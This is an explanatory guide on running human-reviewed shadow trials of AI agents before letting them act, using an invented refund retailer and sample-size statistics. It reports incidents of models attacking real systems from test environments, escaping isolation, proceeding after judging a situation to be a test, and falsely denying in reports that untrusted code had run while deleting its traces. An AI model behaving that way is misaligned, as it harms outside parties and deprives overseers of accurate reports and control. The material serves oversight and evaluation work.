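# Human review of an AI agent's recommendations before it is allowed to act

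## What the validation stage is and how it differs from approving an action

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as searches, databases and other software. Organisations use agents to answer customers, sort invoices, keep computer systems running and, in the US state of Utah, renew prescriptions. Much of this work ends in execution, which means taking an action that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment, altering a record or sending a message.

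Before an organisation lets an agent act, it can run a validation stage, in which the agent works on real cases but only makes recommendations. People judge the recommendations, and nobody carries out an action just because the agent recommended it. The organisation uses these judgments to decide whether the agent may later act, on which cases and within what limits.

Action approval looks similar to the validation stage but has a different purpose. A person gives permission for one particular action, and the software then carries it out. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both arrangements. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that the phrase conveys very little about what the person can see, decide or change.

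### From the case to the action

Most current agents are built around a language model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, lists the other components as instructions, memory, an ability to plan, and tools. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, such as one to look up an order. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. Some tools only read information, while others write, meaning they change data or start a transaction in another system.

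Suppose a retailer has an agent that handles 400 refund requests a week. For each request, the agent recommends paying, refusing, or referring the case to a member of staff. The retailer wants to let the agent issue refunds of up to $200 by itself. A customer writes that a $140 coat arrived torn. The agent reads the message and the refund policy, looks up the order, opens the delivery record and the customer's photograph, and checks for earlier refunds. It decides on paying and prepares a request to the payment system with the order number, the amount and the card. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet, but once the payment system runs the request, the money has left the retailer's account.

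The best place to pause the agent is after it has finished its request but before the request reaches the payment system. By then the recommendation includes an action, evidence and reasons, but has had no effect. Reviewers who stop the agent earlier, at its plan, have to judge an intention without evidence, while those who step in later are auditing payments already made. Some commercial products support this pause directly. AWS's engineering guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a setting that returns the agent's finished request to the surrounding application, which can show it to a person, check it, change it or reject it.

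An agent can act well before its final step, for example by emailing the customer to ask for a clearer photograph, even if that feels like research. The agent's permissions also have to prevent it from acting, because an instruction to hold back may fail. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a scenario in which an agent that installs security patches has broad rights to change files. When someone also asks it to clean up the firewall logs, it deletes them because its permissions allow it. In the validation stage, therefore, the invented retailer's agent can read the order system but has no credentials for the payment system.

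It is debatable whether an agent should pay out money at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, along with dismissing staff and controlling safety equipment. The invented retailer responds to this concern with its $200 limit, which caps the loss on any one case. But 400 refunds of $200 a week would still total $80,000, so the firm needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes as well as how much one mistake can cost.

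It also needs to define in advance which mistakes matter most. A serious error is a recommendation that would have caused one of the defined harms if someone had carried it out. For the invented retailer, that means recommending payment when the agent should have refused or referred the request. A wrong refusal also counts against the agent's accuracy, but the customer can complain and still get the money, whereas the retailer will seldom recover a payment it should never have made.

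### Running beside the real process

Medicine has used this arrangement, called a silent trial, for some time. A model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them do not see the predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUC, a measure on which 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, was 0.90 on test images from the original collection but 0.50 on 523 kidneys from the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, it flagged all 523 as obstructed.

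The new patients were younger, but the main cause was that the new images were in a different file format from the originals. Once the team converted the files, the score on the same kidneys rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. No child's treatment had depended on the faulty predictions. This model produced a single probability, so it was much simpler than an agent that searches records and writes out reasons. But an agent connects to more systems, so this kind of fault can go unnoticed in more places.

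Software teams often call the same arrangement shadow mode, although GitHub's *Safe Rollout* uses "shadow evaluation" only for trials of real changes on a safe target. *The Integrator Advantage* recommends shadow mode as the most important discipline in a company's first agent project, because it reveals missing data, fragile connections, needless escalations and employees' unrecorded correction work. At the invented retailer, staff would still decide all 400 requests. The agent would work on the same requests in parallel, and reviewers would judge its recommendations.

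Organisations tend to skimp on judging the agent's recommendations. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, screened 891 articles and found 75 that described such trials. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial in health care. Even a log from three months of running an agent in the background is of little use until somebody has compared the agent's recommendations with sound decisions.

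Even a well-run trial cannot answer some questions. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that a silent deployment can test diagnostic performance and technical reliability on incoming cases but cannot directly show that pathologists' workload or reporting time will fall. Likewise, while staff still decide every refund request, nobody can observe how much work the agent would save them.

### Approving one action

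In action approval, the agent pauses before a particular step and waits for a reviewer's decision. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and data sources, and the possible consequences, and setting a time limit for the response. If nobody responds in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. The table compares action approval with the validation stage.

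| | Validation stage | Action approval |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The agent's record over many cases | One proposed action |
| The question | Is the agent good enough at cases of this kind to act on them? | Should this action go ahead now? |
| What the review produces | Evidence for or against giving the agent more freedom | Permission or refusal |
| Sampling | Allowed: reviewers can judge some cases and estimate the rest | Not allowed: each action that needs permission needs its own |
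| Time available | Days or weeks, since no customer is waiting for the reviewer | Minutes or hours, since the customer and the agent are both waiting |
| Cost of a reviewer's mistake | A wrong estimate, which may later let many bad actions through | One bad action goes ahead, or one good action does not |

Approvals help validate an agent only if the reviewers were really checking its recommendations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of its coding agent in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6% of them stopped it. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic checker, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the figure may not carry over to a refunds desk. But in either setting, the approval rate cannot show how often an agent is right unless somebody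 has measured how many errors the reviewer misses. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and its reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors. The reviewer stops about seven, and the log shows about 993 approvals. The log would show the same number for an agent that made only seven mistakes if a careful reviewer caught them all.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent with a good record will be right in the next case. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 would still get about four of the invented retailer's 400 weekly requests wrong, and reviewers couldn't tell from the record which four. A good record also may not hold when conditions change. The kidney model had a good record until the file format changed. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, therefore recommends returning a system to shadow mode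 when its unsupported actions increase or the coverage of its monitoring data changes. It also recommends always having a way to pass unfamiliar cases to a human.

So an organisation will usually want both a validation stage and action approval. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or merely observes. The organisation can use evidence from the validation stage to choose among these levels, and then use action approval where a person is still needed. The invented retailer might conclude from its validation stage that the agent can pay small claims for lost parcels, and still have a manager approve every refund above $200.

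Many systems let a reviewer approve an action once and then automatically allow all later actions of the same pattern. AWS observes that this moves human judgement from each action to the moment when the reviewer grants the permission. This shortcut deserves suspicion because the reviewer has in effect made a decision about the agent, the kind that a validation stage exists to inform, on the evidence of one case. AWS accepts such standing permissions for routine operations if they are narrow and revocable, and advises against open-ended ones.

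### Approvals that double as evidence

Some organisations combine validation and approval. A person approves each action before the software carries it out, and the organisation also counts the approvals and rejections as validation data. Utah's prescription pilot is one example. With this arrangement, nobody does the work twice, the agent's actions are tested under real conditions, and a person still checks each one first.

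However, the data are less reliable because the reviewer has a queue to clear. The University of Kent post describes a hypothetical member of staff with dozens of student enquiries waiting, a short summary of each and a button to approve. Approving is the quickest way to clear the queue, especially if rejecting a recommendation takes several steps or a written justification. The reviewer also starts from the agent's answer, with the relevant facts already selected. In the Toronto trial, clinicians made their decisions without seeing the model's prediction, so any agreement with it reflected their own judgement. It is hard to tell how much judgement is involved when a hurried reviewer agrees with an answer already on the screen.

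The second, less visible loss is that an approved action alters the outcome that would have tested the recommendation. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer claims that a parcel never came. The agent recommends paying, and the reviewer approves. The customer now has no reason to write again, and the retailer has no reason to trace the parcel. If staff had held the claim for a few days, the courier might have produced a signed delivery slip, but instead the recommendation goes into the data as correct.

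Hospitals face the same difficulty. According to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a model that can affect the outcomes it predicts may appear to get worse while its performance is stable. For example, when a correct warning leads to treatment that keeps the patient well, the warning looks like a false alarm. There is no standard correction, because the distortion can make a hospital model look worse than it is, while in refunds it makes the agent look better.

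If staff refuse a claim that the agent would have paid, a pure validation stage also can't show how paying it would have turned out. But the outcome did not depend on the agent's recommendation, and reviewers can compare that recommendation with the staff member's independent decision. The mixed form therefore makes more sense after a period of pure recommending than in place of one.

### Four things to judge

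Reviewers check a recommendation's accuracy, evidence, explanation and fit with policy. A bad recommendation often fails several of these checks, but it can fail any one of them and pass the other three, as four cases from the invented refund example illustrate.

Accuracy is whether the recommendation was right. Suppose the courier's system lists a parcel as lost. The agent checks that system, which is the proper source, truthfully states that it relied on the entry, and recommends paying, as the policy provides for lost parcels. But the entry is wrong and the customer has the parcel, so the recommendation is a serious error. Reviewers will find it only by comparing the recommendation with what happened, or with the decision of someone who investigated further.

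To judge the evidence, the reviewer checks whether what the agent looked at supports its recommendation. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, and the policy limit is 30 days. The agent correctly recommends refusing, but it never opened the delivery record. It says openly that it took the request to be late because the customer wrote that the shoes came "last month", which would fit a delivery 20 days ago just as well.

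This sort of luck is common on some tasks. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested four models on written business procedures. On a task of vetting business customers, models that received the whole procedure at once skipped every prescribed check in 31% to 49% of their correct answers. That was an extreme case, and across all the procedures such answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials.

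An explanation fails when the stated reason did not produce the recommendation. Another late request arrives, this time in an angry message. The agent opens the delivery record, recommends refusing and cites the 30-day limit. The record supports this decision and the policy requires it. But if a reviewer changes the delivery date to last week and keeps the angry wording, the agent still recommends refusing. The recommendation was based on the customer's tone, so the agent may wrongly refuse the next angry customer who is well within the limit. Reviewing what the agent did will not reveal this. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) presents a detailed audit of agents' conduct but acknowledges that the audit cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to lead to a correct output.

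Fit with policy covers how the agent proposes to act as well as what it decides. Suppose a photograph proves that a coat was faulty, and the agent recommends a refund for that reason and says so. If the review scores only the choice to pay, refuse or refer, the agent is correct. But the agent also agreed to the customer's request to send the money to a different card, which breaks the retailer's rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase.

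When Cao and colleagues ran three models through simulated airline and retail customer service, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one breach, depending on the model and the setting. They define a breach broadly, including unanswered questions and misread wishes, and treat every breach as equally bad. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a breach in 48 of 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a perfect outcome score. In its wider set of runs, the most common breach was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the benchmark's rules forbid but which need not change the outcome for the customer. A retailer may never recover a refund sent to the wrong card, so a count of breaches is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent would be.

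## Setting up the trial and choosing how many cases to review

Reviewers can judge the accuracy, evidence, explanation and policy fit of the agent's recommendations only if it works on real cases under realistic conditions. Before the first case arrives, the organisation removes the agent's power to act and locks the version of everything the agent runs on. It also arranges to save each recommendation as the agent makes it, and to hide the agent's output from the staff who decide the cases. Removing the power to act comes first because a mistake in that step can cost someone money, while the other steps put only the data at risk.

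### Taking away the power to act

The hypothetical retailer's agent has no credentials for the payment system, so the system rejects its requests even if the agent forgets an instruction not to pay. The retailer also has to block every other way the agent could reach the outside world.

A test environment can be connected to the internet even when the prompt says it is sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because Anthropic and the firm supplying the test environment had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into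 real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

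These figures are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would exceed its limits, because a refund agent has no orders to break into anything and Anthropic ran these models without the monitoring that protects its public products. But the cause could occur anywhere. Two organisations each believed that the machines were sealed off from the outside, and neither had checked properly. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July, and the two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a retailer that watches a few hundred cases without seeing trouble has learned almost nothing about whether a path to the outside is open.

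Anthropic concludes that it should have tested every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran. The retailer can do the same in an afternoon by having an engineer log in with the agent's account and try to pay a refund, change an order, email a customer and open an outside website. Every attempt should fail, and the engineer should repeat the attempts whenever someone changes the network or the tools. The engineer should also check tools that only read. A web search sends the agent's query to another company, and opening a message in a shared inbox may mark it as read, so that staff overlook it.

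An agent can escape even a properly sealed environment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is a reason to keep monitoring network traffic after the engineer's tests have passed, and to avoid storing useful passwords on the agent's machine.

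GitHub, a platform where programmers store and work on code, has its own agent workflows, which separate proposing a change from making it. Under what GitHub calls "safe outputs", the agent writes a structured description of the change, and a separate job with its own permissions makes it. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, one program records the agent's proposed operations in a file. A second program, which has the necessary privileges, checks each operation's structure, limits and authorisation before carrying it out.

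The retailer could copy this design by giving its agent a refund tool that only writes the request to a file. During the trial, no program reads the file and pays the refunds. If the retailer later lets the agent act, it connects a program that holds the payment credentials, and the agent keeps using the same tool.

### GitHub's steps from reports to real changes

GitHub advises teams to increase an agent's freedom in steps, because a workflow can be useful long before anyone should trust it to change a live system. The usual order is report-only mode, staged mode, shadow evaluation if needed, and then direct changes to the live system.

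In report-only mode, the retailer's agent might write that a customer seems to be owed money for a torn coat. In staged mode, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the workflow runs in full, but the software skips every write and shows a detailed preview of it instead. The preview for the coat would contain the whole payment request, so a reviewer could spot a refund going to the wrong card, which the report would not show. Most of a validation stage therefore runs in staged mode, as GitHub defines it.

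Staged mode is useful when the main risk is poor judgement. Maintainers can review the proposed actions, compare alternatives and decide whether the workflow's choices are reasonable, but they cannot tell from it whether the real changes would work. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer sends the same claim by email and through the website, and the agent handles both messages at once. Each preview shows a correct $140 refund. The retailer would need a system that records payments to find out whether anything stops the second refund.

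GitHub recommends shadow evaluation for such questions. This is a write-path test in which the workflow makes its real changes on a safe target. GitHub considers it necessary when a team needs to check simultaneous or duplicate actions, permissions, or changes that span repositories (projects' stores of files). It is also the right choice when maintainers need to inspect the state that the agent's actions produce and a preview of its intended actions is not enough.

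GitHub warns against letting the test target become a second permanent system. The live system remains the authoritative record of what happened, and the team should be able to discard the test target. In GitHub's example, one repository holds live events and people's later decisions, a second holds the agent's predictions, corrections to them and reports, and a temporary third receives the test changes. The retailer's equivalents would be its order system, a separate database for the trial and a test copy of the payment system.

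GitHub presents all this as guidance and gives no figures on how well it works. The guidance is also meant for software teams, which can usually reverse a bad change to their code. A retailer may find it harder to recover a payment sent to the wrong person, so it has more reason to do a write-path test, even if the previews look perfect.

### Fixing the versions and saving the case record

A trial measures one agent. If the retailer switches to a new model after 150 of 300 cases, it will have only 150 cases on each agent, and the old agent's successes are weak evidence about the new one. The retailer therefore keeps the model, prompt, tools and refund policy fixed during the trial, and restarts the count if it changes any of them in a way that matters. It should ask its supplier for a dated version of the model, since a name like "latest" can refer to different models in different months.

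The data that the agent reads will keep changing, and should, as they will in real use. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) shows how to handle this with TrialGPT 2.0, a system that suggests clinical trials a patient might join. Participating hospitals refreshed their lists of open trials every week. In the part of the study that followed new cases, the system used the current list, and the researchers recorded which list each run used.

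The case record has to preserve that kind of detail for every case. GitHub's rule is to store a prediction when the workflow makes it and never to reconstruct it from logs afterwards. If the courier corrects its entry for the parcel wrongly listed as lost two days after the agent recommends paying, a reviewer who checks the courier's system later that week would conclude that the agent had ignored a delivery. But the agent read its evidence correctly, and the firm should ask whether it can trust early reports of lost parcels. Running the case again wouldn't settle whether the agent had made a mistake, because the entry has changed and language models can give different answers to the same input.

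For the $140 coat, the record would contain the customer's message, the photograph itself, the delivery record as it stood at the time, the policy text, every tool call with its result, the proposed refund, the agent's reasons, the time and all the version numbers. A link to the photograph is not enough, because the customer or a clean-up program may delete the file.

The surrounding software should write this record, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks in workspaces where an untrusted file could load in place of a trusted software component. They compared the agents' final reports with independent logs. In three reports, agents denied that the untrusted code had run, although the logs for one of those trials showed 19 runs. In 10 trials,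 agents had deleted or overwritten the marker the code left, so inspecting the workspace would not have revealed that the code had run either. This deliberate trap would be rare at a refunds desk, but a reviewer who has only the agent's report could not tell when something similar had happened.

The record also has to include cases that failed for technical reasons. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs trials of this kind in pathology departments. If a model crashes or returns an invalid result, the software can save a standard "failed" result so that the case stays in the count. It also skips tissue slides it has already submitted to the same version of the model, so that none is counted twice. If the retailer's agent timed out on 20 of 400 requests and someone dropped those 20, the agent's score would cover only the requests it could finish, which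 are probably the easier ones.

Facts about a case continue to arrive after the agent has finished, and some are less trustworthy than they look. GitHub recommends recording whether a person or a program made each later correction, whether it was manual or automatic, how much the team trusts it and which system it came from. For example, the retailer's staff might refuse a claim, as the agent recommended, and find the order marked "refunded" two weeks later. A manager may have found proof that the parcel never arrived, or may have refunded a persistent customer as a gesture. An automatic program may also have refunded everyone affected by a courier's strike. The order would be marked "refunded" in all three cases, but only the proof that the parcel never arrived would show that the agent was wrong.

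### Hiding the output: the medical silent trial

The retailer hides the agent's answer from staff because they may adopt it if they see it. Hospitals do the same in silent trials such as the Toronto kidney study. The researchers freeze the model before the trial starts, and the software stores each prediction where clinicians cannot see it. When the true result is known, sometimes weeks later, the researchers compare it with the stored prediction.

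Hiding the output can be as simple as controlling who has access. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children would stay in hospital. It ran for six months on 1,052 admissions, and clinicians could not see its predictions. A chatbot's output is harder to hide, because somebody has to ask it a question. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), a trial at Singapore General Hospital, five nurses and five junior doctors had to make their own decision about a patient before asking the chatbot. The same ten people then reported whether its advice agreed with their decision. They may have been generous in judging agreement, so the retailer would do better to have someone who did not handle the case make the comparison.

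A trial of a cancer model in New York shows how useful a good silent trial can be. Some lung tumours have a mutation in a gene called EGFR, and whether it is present determines the best first treatment. Genetic sequencing is the most reliable way to detect the mutation, but it typically took about 18 days at this hospital. A rapid test took two days but used up some of the small tissue sample. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, describe a model they built called EAGLE, which estimates the chance of a mutation from an image of the tissue. Patients with very low or very high scores could skip the rapid test, and the rest would still have it.

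The researchers chose the cut-off scores using older cases, then ran the model on new patients from May to August 2024 without changing them. On 197 samples, the model reached an AUC of 0.890, close to the 0.896 on the older cases. With the most permissive cut-offs, the hospital could have avoided 43% of rapid tests, as expected from the older cases. With the strictest cut-offs, it could have avoided 18%, less than the 25% the researchers had expected.

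The researchers had fixed the cut-offs beforehand, so they could not have chosen them to suit the new patients. They had also limited the analysis to samples from the original tumour, because EAGLE had done worse on tumours that had spread. But four months of work produced only 197 usable samples. Under the most permissive cut-offs, 96.3% of the patients whom the new procedure cleared of the mutation did not have it, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.0% to 99.2%. The wrong all-clears could therefore number anywhere from fewer than one to seven in every 100 patients cleared. The researchers also found too few missed mutations to work out why the model missed them.

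Few trials are as well documented. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of medical AI after its development, and only 18 met its criteria. In those that tested a model in new conditions, models that had done well on old data often did not do as well. Like the Adelaide review, it also found that silent trials still follow no standard method. The studies came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards medical imaging, where a model produces one score per image. A firm testing an agent that uses several tools can borrow the design of a silent trial, but it will find few published results to compare with its own.

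### How many cases show a low error rate

Given EAGLE's wide range, the invented retailer needs to work out how many cases it must review. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than 1% of the agent's recommendations are serious errors. The simplest situation is that reviewers find no serious errors.

If the true rate of serious errors is p, one case is free of them with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row are free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the observed run less than 5% of the time, and so the upper limit is the rate at which

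(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n. After 100 clean cases, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. After 250, the limit is about 1.2%, which is still above the target. The retailer needs 299 clean cases to meet the target, according to the exact formula.

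The trial can continue after one serious error, but the retailer then needs to review more cases. There must be enough that an agent with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making at most one error. The same calculation for larger numbers of errors gives this table.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

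The plan should specify in advance which row applies. Requiring zero serious errors often fails good agents. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without one, but a 92% chance of making no more than one in 473. About 175 extra reviews therefore make the retailer much less likely to reject a good agent.

Whether 1% is the right target depends on how much harm the errors do. At the invented retailer, a rate of 1% would mean losing at most about $800 a week. A retailer might accept that, but a hospital would want a far lower rate for errors that can injure someone. Lower targets require many more cases. To show a rate below 0.1%, reviewers need about 3,000 cases with no errors.

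The formula assumes that the reviewed cases are a random sample of those the agent will later handle. If reviewers pick the cases themselves, they may choose short or interesting ones. The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. If the courier's system malfunctions one day, 20 recommendations may fail for the same reason, so the sample should cover several weeks even if one busy week could supply 299 cases. Finally, the formula assumes that reviewers notice the errors, so a clean record from careless reviewers is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

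### Counting each class of case separately

The invented retailer receives 400 requests a week, so it could collect 300 in a few days. But a low overall error rate can hide frequent errors in a small, risky group of requests. Suppose that 5% of requests are for refunds of $150 to $200, the largest the agent would pay by itself. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Even if the agent's recommendations were correct in all 15, the true rate of serious errors among these high-value refunds could be as high as 18%.

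So the retailer counts cases separately for each class it wants to let the agent act on. Reviewers can check a random sample of the common requests and every high-value one. At 20 a week, however, 300 high-value refunds take 15 weeks to review. By then the supplier may have withdrawn the model or the retailer may have changed its policy, and the count would have to start again.

Old cases can fill some of the gap. The retailer can run the agent on last year's high-value requests if it restores each record to how it stood when staff made the decision. Otherwise the agent may read a later note, such as "refused, customer had the parcel", and copy the answer. Old cases also reflect last year's products, customers and frauds, which may differ from this year's.

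Staff can also write cases themselves, which is the only practical way to see how the agent handles something rare, such as a customer who splits one large claim into two smaller ones. But whoever writes the cases decides how hard they are and how often each trick appears, so the agent's error rate on them can't be used as an estimate of its error rate on real customers.

For this reason the retailer reports the three kinds of case separately. After five weeks it might have found no serious errors in 100 live high-value refunds or 200 old ones, and two in 50 constructed cases. The live cases put the serious error rate below about 3%, and the old ones put it below about 1.5% if this year's requests resemble last year's. The constructed cases reveal two weaknesses to investigate. Merging them all into "two errors in 350" would give a rate of 0.6%, which doesn't describe any group of customers.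 On this evidence the retailer could reasonably keep requiring a person's approval for high-value refunds while it collects more live cases, and decide about the common classes earlier.

### Checking every week until the agent passes

If a manager checks the results every week and ends the trial as soon as the agent passes, a poor agent gets many chances to pass by luck. An agent whose true rate of serious errors is exactly 1% should fail, but it has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 299 new cases. If reviewers judge a fresh batch of 299 every week and stop at the first batch without one, the agent's chance of passing within ten weeks is 40%.

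Keeping every earlier error in the count helps but does not remove the problem. Suppose the retailer checks at each sample size in the table, and the agent passes if it has made no errors at 299 cases, one at 473, two at 628 or three at 773. Each rule alone would pass the 1% agent just under 5% of the time, but together they pass it almost 11% of the time. Further checks would raise that figure.

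The simplest remedy is to write down the number of cases and the permitted number of errors before the trial, and to test for a pass only once. If the retailer wants several checks, it can divide the 5% among them. With four planned checks, each gets 1.25%, and the agent then needs 437 cases without an error to pass at the first check.

The retailer can still stop the trial as soon as the agent has made more errors than the plan permits, since stopping early to fail an agent cannot produce a false pass. Engineers should also check for technical faults every day, but they must not repair the agent after a bad week and continue the count as if it were the same agent.

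### What a trial without execution cannot show

The longer an agent's usual chain of actions, the less of it a trial of this kind covers, because later actions can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the retailer's agent needs a clearer photograph of a damaged lamp. In real use it would email the customer, read the reply and decide. In the trial it cannot send the email, so the case ends there. Reviewers can judge whether asking was sensible, but they never see how the agent would have used the answer. If staff ask the customer a different question, the real case may no longer match the one the agent would have handled.

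The trial also doesn't show how people will react to the agent's decisions. Customers may learn which stories get a quick refund and tell others, and later requests will then differ from those in the trial. Similarly, in medicine, *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring an outcome close to the model's task, and prospective trials, especially randomised ones, for finding out whether patients do better. EAGLE's developers likewise call for a trial in which doctors act on its predictions.

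Reactions inside the organisation can be just as hard to foresee. Penda, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, introduced an assistant based on a language model that checked clinicians' decisions during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that when Penda's staff followed clinicians at work, they found that many clinics' systems were so slow that the assistant's feedback came too late. Earlier testing had not revealed this problem. Penda also adjusted the alerts in response to clinicians' comments, so that people would not tire of them. If the assistant's answers are hidden from staff during a trial, the results will not show whether it is too slow unless somebody records its response times and knows how quickly staff need the answers.

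The trial also doesn't test the last technical step, carrying out the payment. The payment system might time out after it has paid, and the agent might then try again and pay twice. The system might also read 140.00 as 14,000. A write-path test can catch only the faults that the test copy of the payment system reproduces, so the first real payments still need close attention.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and went ahead. An experimental model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and continued anyway. Anthropic warns that these runs were not a controlled comparison,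 but the belief affected what two of the three models did.

A refund agent that suspects it is in a trial might be more careful than usual, or less careful. The retailer can make this suspicion less likely by using live cases and giving the agent the same prompt and tools it would have in real use, without mentioning a trial. The retailer can also search the saved reasoning for remarks about tests. Such a search would have found Mythos 5's remarks, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. The retailer therefore has to compare the agent's first real refunds with its trial record and treat a clear difference as a reason to stop.

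## Judging whether the recommendations are correct

At the end of the trial, the retailer has a case record for every request but no list of right answers. To score the agent, it needs a reference decision for each case, which it will treat as correct. This decision can come from a person who decides the case independently, from what happens later, or from a panel, and each source can be wrong in different ways.

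### Where reference decisions come from

The easiest way to check an agent's recommendation is to compare it with the decision staff already make, while the agent's output is hidden from them. If they have seen the output, a match is much weaker evidence that the recommendation is correct. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of research on remote care, reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of 102,059 online consultations. The clinicians could see the list, so the review treats the figure as a measure of agreement rather than accuracy.

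Independent experts also make mistakes and disagree. To check the answer key for *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of AI models on insurance claims, four claims experts working in two pairs made yes-or-no judgements without seeing the key. The two experts in each pair separately judged the same claims, using complete files and written rules. They agreed 91.5% of the time in one pair and 91.3% in the other, so one of the two was wrong in about one judgement in twelve. Staff at a busy refunds desk are unlikely to do better. If the retailer relies on one staff member per case, it will blame the agent for some of that person's errors. When the agent and the staff member make the same mistake, the retailer will count it as a success.

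A later outcome can expose mistakes that everyone made at the time, such as paying for a parcel that the courier wrongly listed as lost. But this evidence can take weeks to arrive and often never does.

Staff decisions also affect which outcomes the retailer sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this problem, known as selective labels, with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Customers may complain about a refund wrongly refused but seldom about one wrongly paid, so later outcomes tend not to reveal wrong payments, the errors the retailer most needs to find.

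The retailer could try to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases. However, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person deciding may have known something the record omits. An employee might have refused a claim because the customer's story changed during a phone call. That claim would differ from paid claims that look the same on file.

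De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the record is complete. If staff refuse every claim of some type, for example, there are no paid claims of that type to learn from. They propose using the cases that experts decide consistently. The retailer could treat a refusal as correct when all its experienced staff would refuse, but this fails if they all share the same misconception.

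Panels are slower and more expensive, so they suit disputed cases best. The members read the whole file, including evidence that arrived later, and agree on a decision. A panel can still reach the wrong decision if one senior member dominates or if everyone trusts the same faulty record.

Language models could replace the panel at a lower price, but they tend to grade more leniently than human experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged AI answers, and each rated 14 to 32 percentage points more of them appropriate than the stricter of two independent clinicians did. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological images, a model judge passed 27% of the items that a human expert had failed, but failed only 7% of those the expert had passed. A retailer that uses a second model to score its agent therefore has to check that model's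 scores against human ones first.

The panel should settle disagreements between people, and the agent's answer should not affect which cases the panel sees. The fictional retailer can have two experienced employees decide each sampled request separately, without seeing the agent's output, and send the case to the panel if they disagree.

### Rechecking agreements as well as disagreements

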